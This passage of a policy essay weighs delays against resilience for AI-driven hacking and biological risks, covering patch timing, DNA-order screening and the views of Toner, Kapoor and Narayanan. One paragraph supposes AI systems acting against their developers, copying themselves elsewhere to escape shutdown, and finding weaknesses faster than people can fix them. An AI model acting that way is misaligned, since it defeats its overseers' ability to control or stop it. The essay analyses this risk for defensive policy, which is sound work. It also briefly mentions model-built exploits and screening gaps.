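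Flaws now seem easier to find than to fix. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth, who wrote in November 2026 that people were discovering three times as many vulnerabilities as a year earlier. She put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attackers strike on average a week before a fix is out. Part of the increase may be good news, since defenders are finding flaws too. A few flaws that attackers had known about for months may also have lowered the average a lot.

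If her figure is right, faster patching can solve only part of the problem. An organisation that takes 30 days to install a fix is exposed for 37 days. Cutting the 30 days to 10 still leaves it exposed for 17, and even installing the fix immediately would leave it exposed for seven. Early access can shorten those seven days, because it lets defenders find the flaw before attackers do. But a published fix also shows attackers where to look, which is how GLM-5.3 built its exploits for Firefox.

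Hurried repairs can cause damage too. Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, several large banks and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that officials have publicly tied only the NSA failure to AI. The agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and JPMorgan Chase a software bug. In *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio denies that the country is under systemic attack. Senator Mark Warner thinks the pressure to patch many systems at once is straining software that wasn't built for that pace.

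The institutions that would help are also short of people. Mother Jones reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has lost over 1,000 employees since the Trump administration began, and that the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million. Perlroth says firms that help victims after a break-in have a six-month backlog. That is about as long as the whole adaptation buffer for hacking.

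### Biology: screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, wherever they got the instructions. Screening therefore works against users of both open and closed models, whether or not anyone has tested the model correctly.

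Screening protects people only if nearly every seller does it. If nine sellers in ten screen their orders, they will stop most careless buyers, but a careful buyer will look for the one that doesn't. The American screening rules that Toner cites, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, applied only to buyers spending federal research money, so a terrorist could avoid them by using other funds. In a test reported in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Some companies may have improved since, but the result suggests that voluntary screening was far from preventing such purchases.

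A government could require all sellers to do screening fairly quickly, since the software exists. Toner's other measures, such as a universal flu vaccine or factories that can switch to a new treatment, would take far longer than the few months between a closed model and its open equivalent, so work on them has to begin while the capability is only forecast. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices finished the laboratory tasks with or without AI, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests some time may remain.

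### Where adaptation doesn't help

Adaptation works best against harms that happen many times, such as fraud or ransomware. If defences stop 90 percent of attempts, they prevent about 90 percent of the damage. But if one success would be a catastrophe and ten groups try independently, the same defences leave a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Even defences that stop 99 percent of attempts leave a chance of about 10 percent. Repair and compensation do little for people who have died in a pandemic, though fast vaccine production could still save others.

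The buffer can also disappear. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Defenders would get no notice, because the improvement would be available for every copy as soon as somebody published the technique. This worry is realistic, since AISI found that larger token budgets greatly increase the hacking ability of existing models.

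She is even less hopeful about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have never faced machines more capable than themselves. Some of the same defences would help at first. Better-protected systems are harder for AI agents to enter too, and a developer can switch off an agent running on the developer's own computers. Neither would help much if a model had copied itself elsewhere and could find new weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

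### Should resilience come first?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and defend it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say that restricting access to capable models depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are well known and rivals catch up within months. To stop capable models from spreading, a government would have to control open releases and access to hosted models, and keep extending its powers as the technology improved.

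The main evidence Kapoor and Narayanan give comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders for schools, hospitals and power grids.

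The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay they are answering, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge, and that this justifies unusual restrictions. Their own account contains another reason for caution. They explain that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, and that attackers don't face this delay. Hospitals and power companies do, so defenders may have the same tools as attackers but start using them months or years later.

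Resilience also depends on governments doing ordinary work well, like passing budgets and coordinating agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been bad at this and has underinvested, and the cuts at CISA are evidence of this. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that restrictions look attractive mainly because a president can impose them alone, and that if governments rely on them, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could expose an unprepared society to the danger.

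I expect most countries to need both delays and defenses, since the two sides disagree less about the next few months than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and Toner supports limited delays for the same purpose. Anthropic (2026) likewise pairs duties on developers with public investment in defenses against biological and cyber attacks. A four-month delay is worthwhile if hospitals use it to patch their systems, but otherwise it only postpones an attack.
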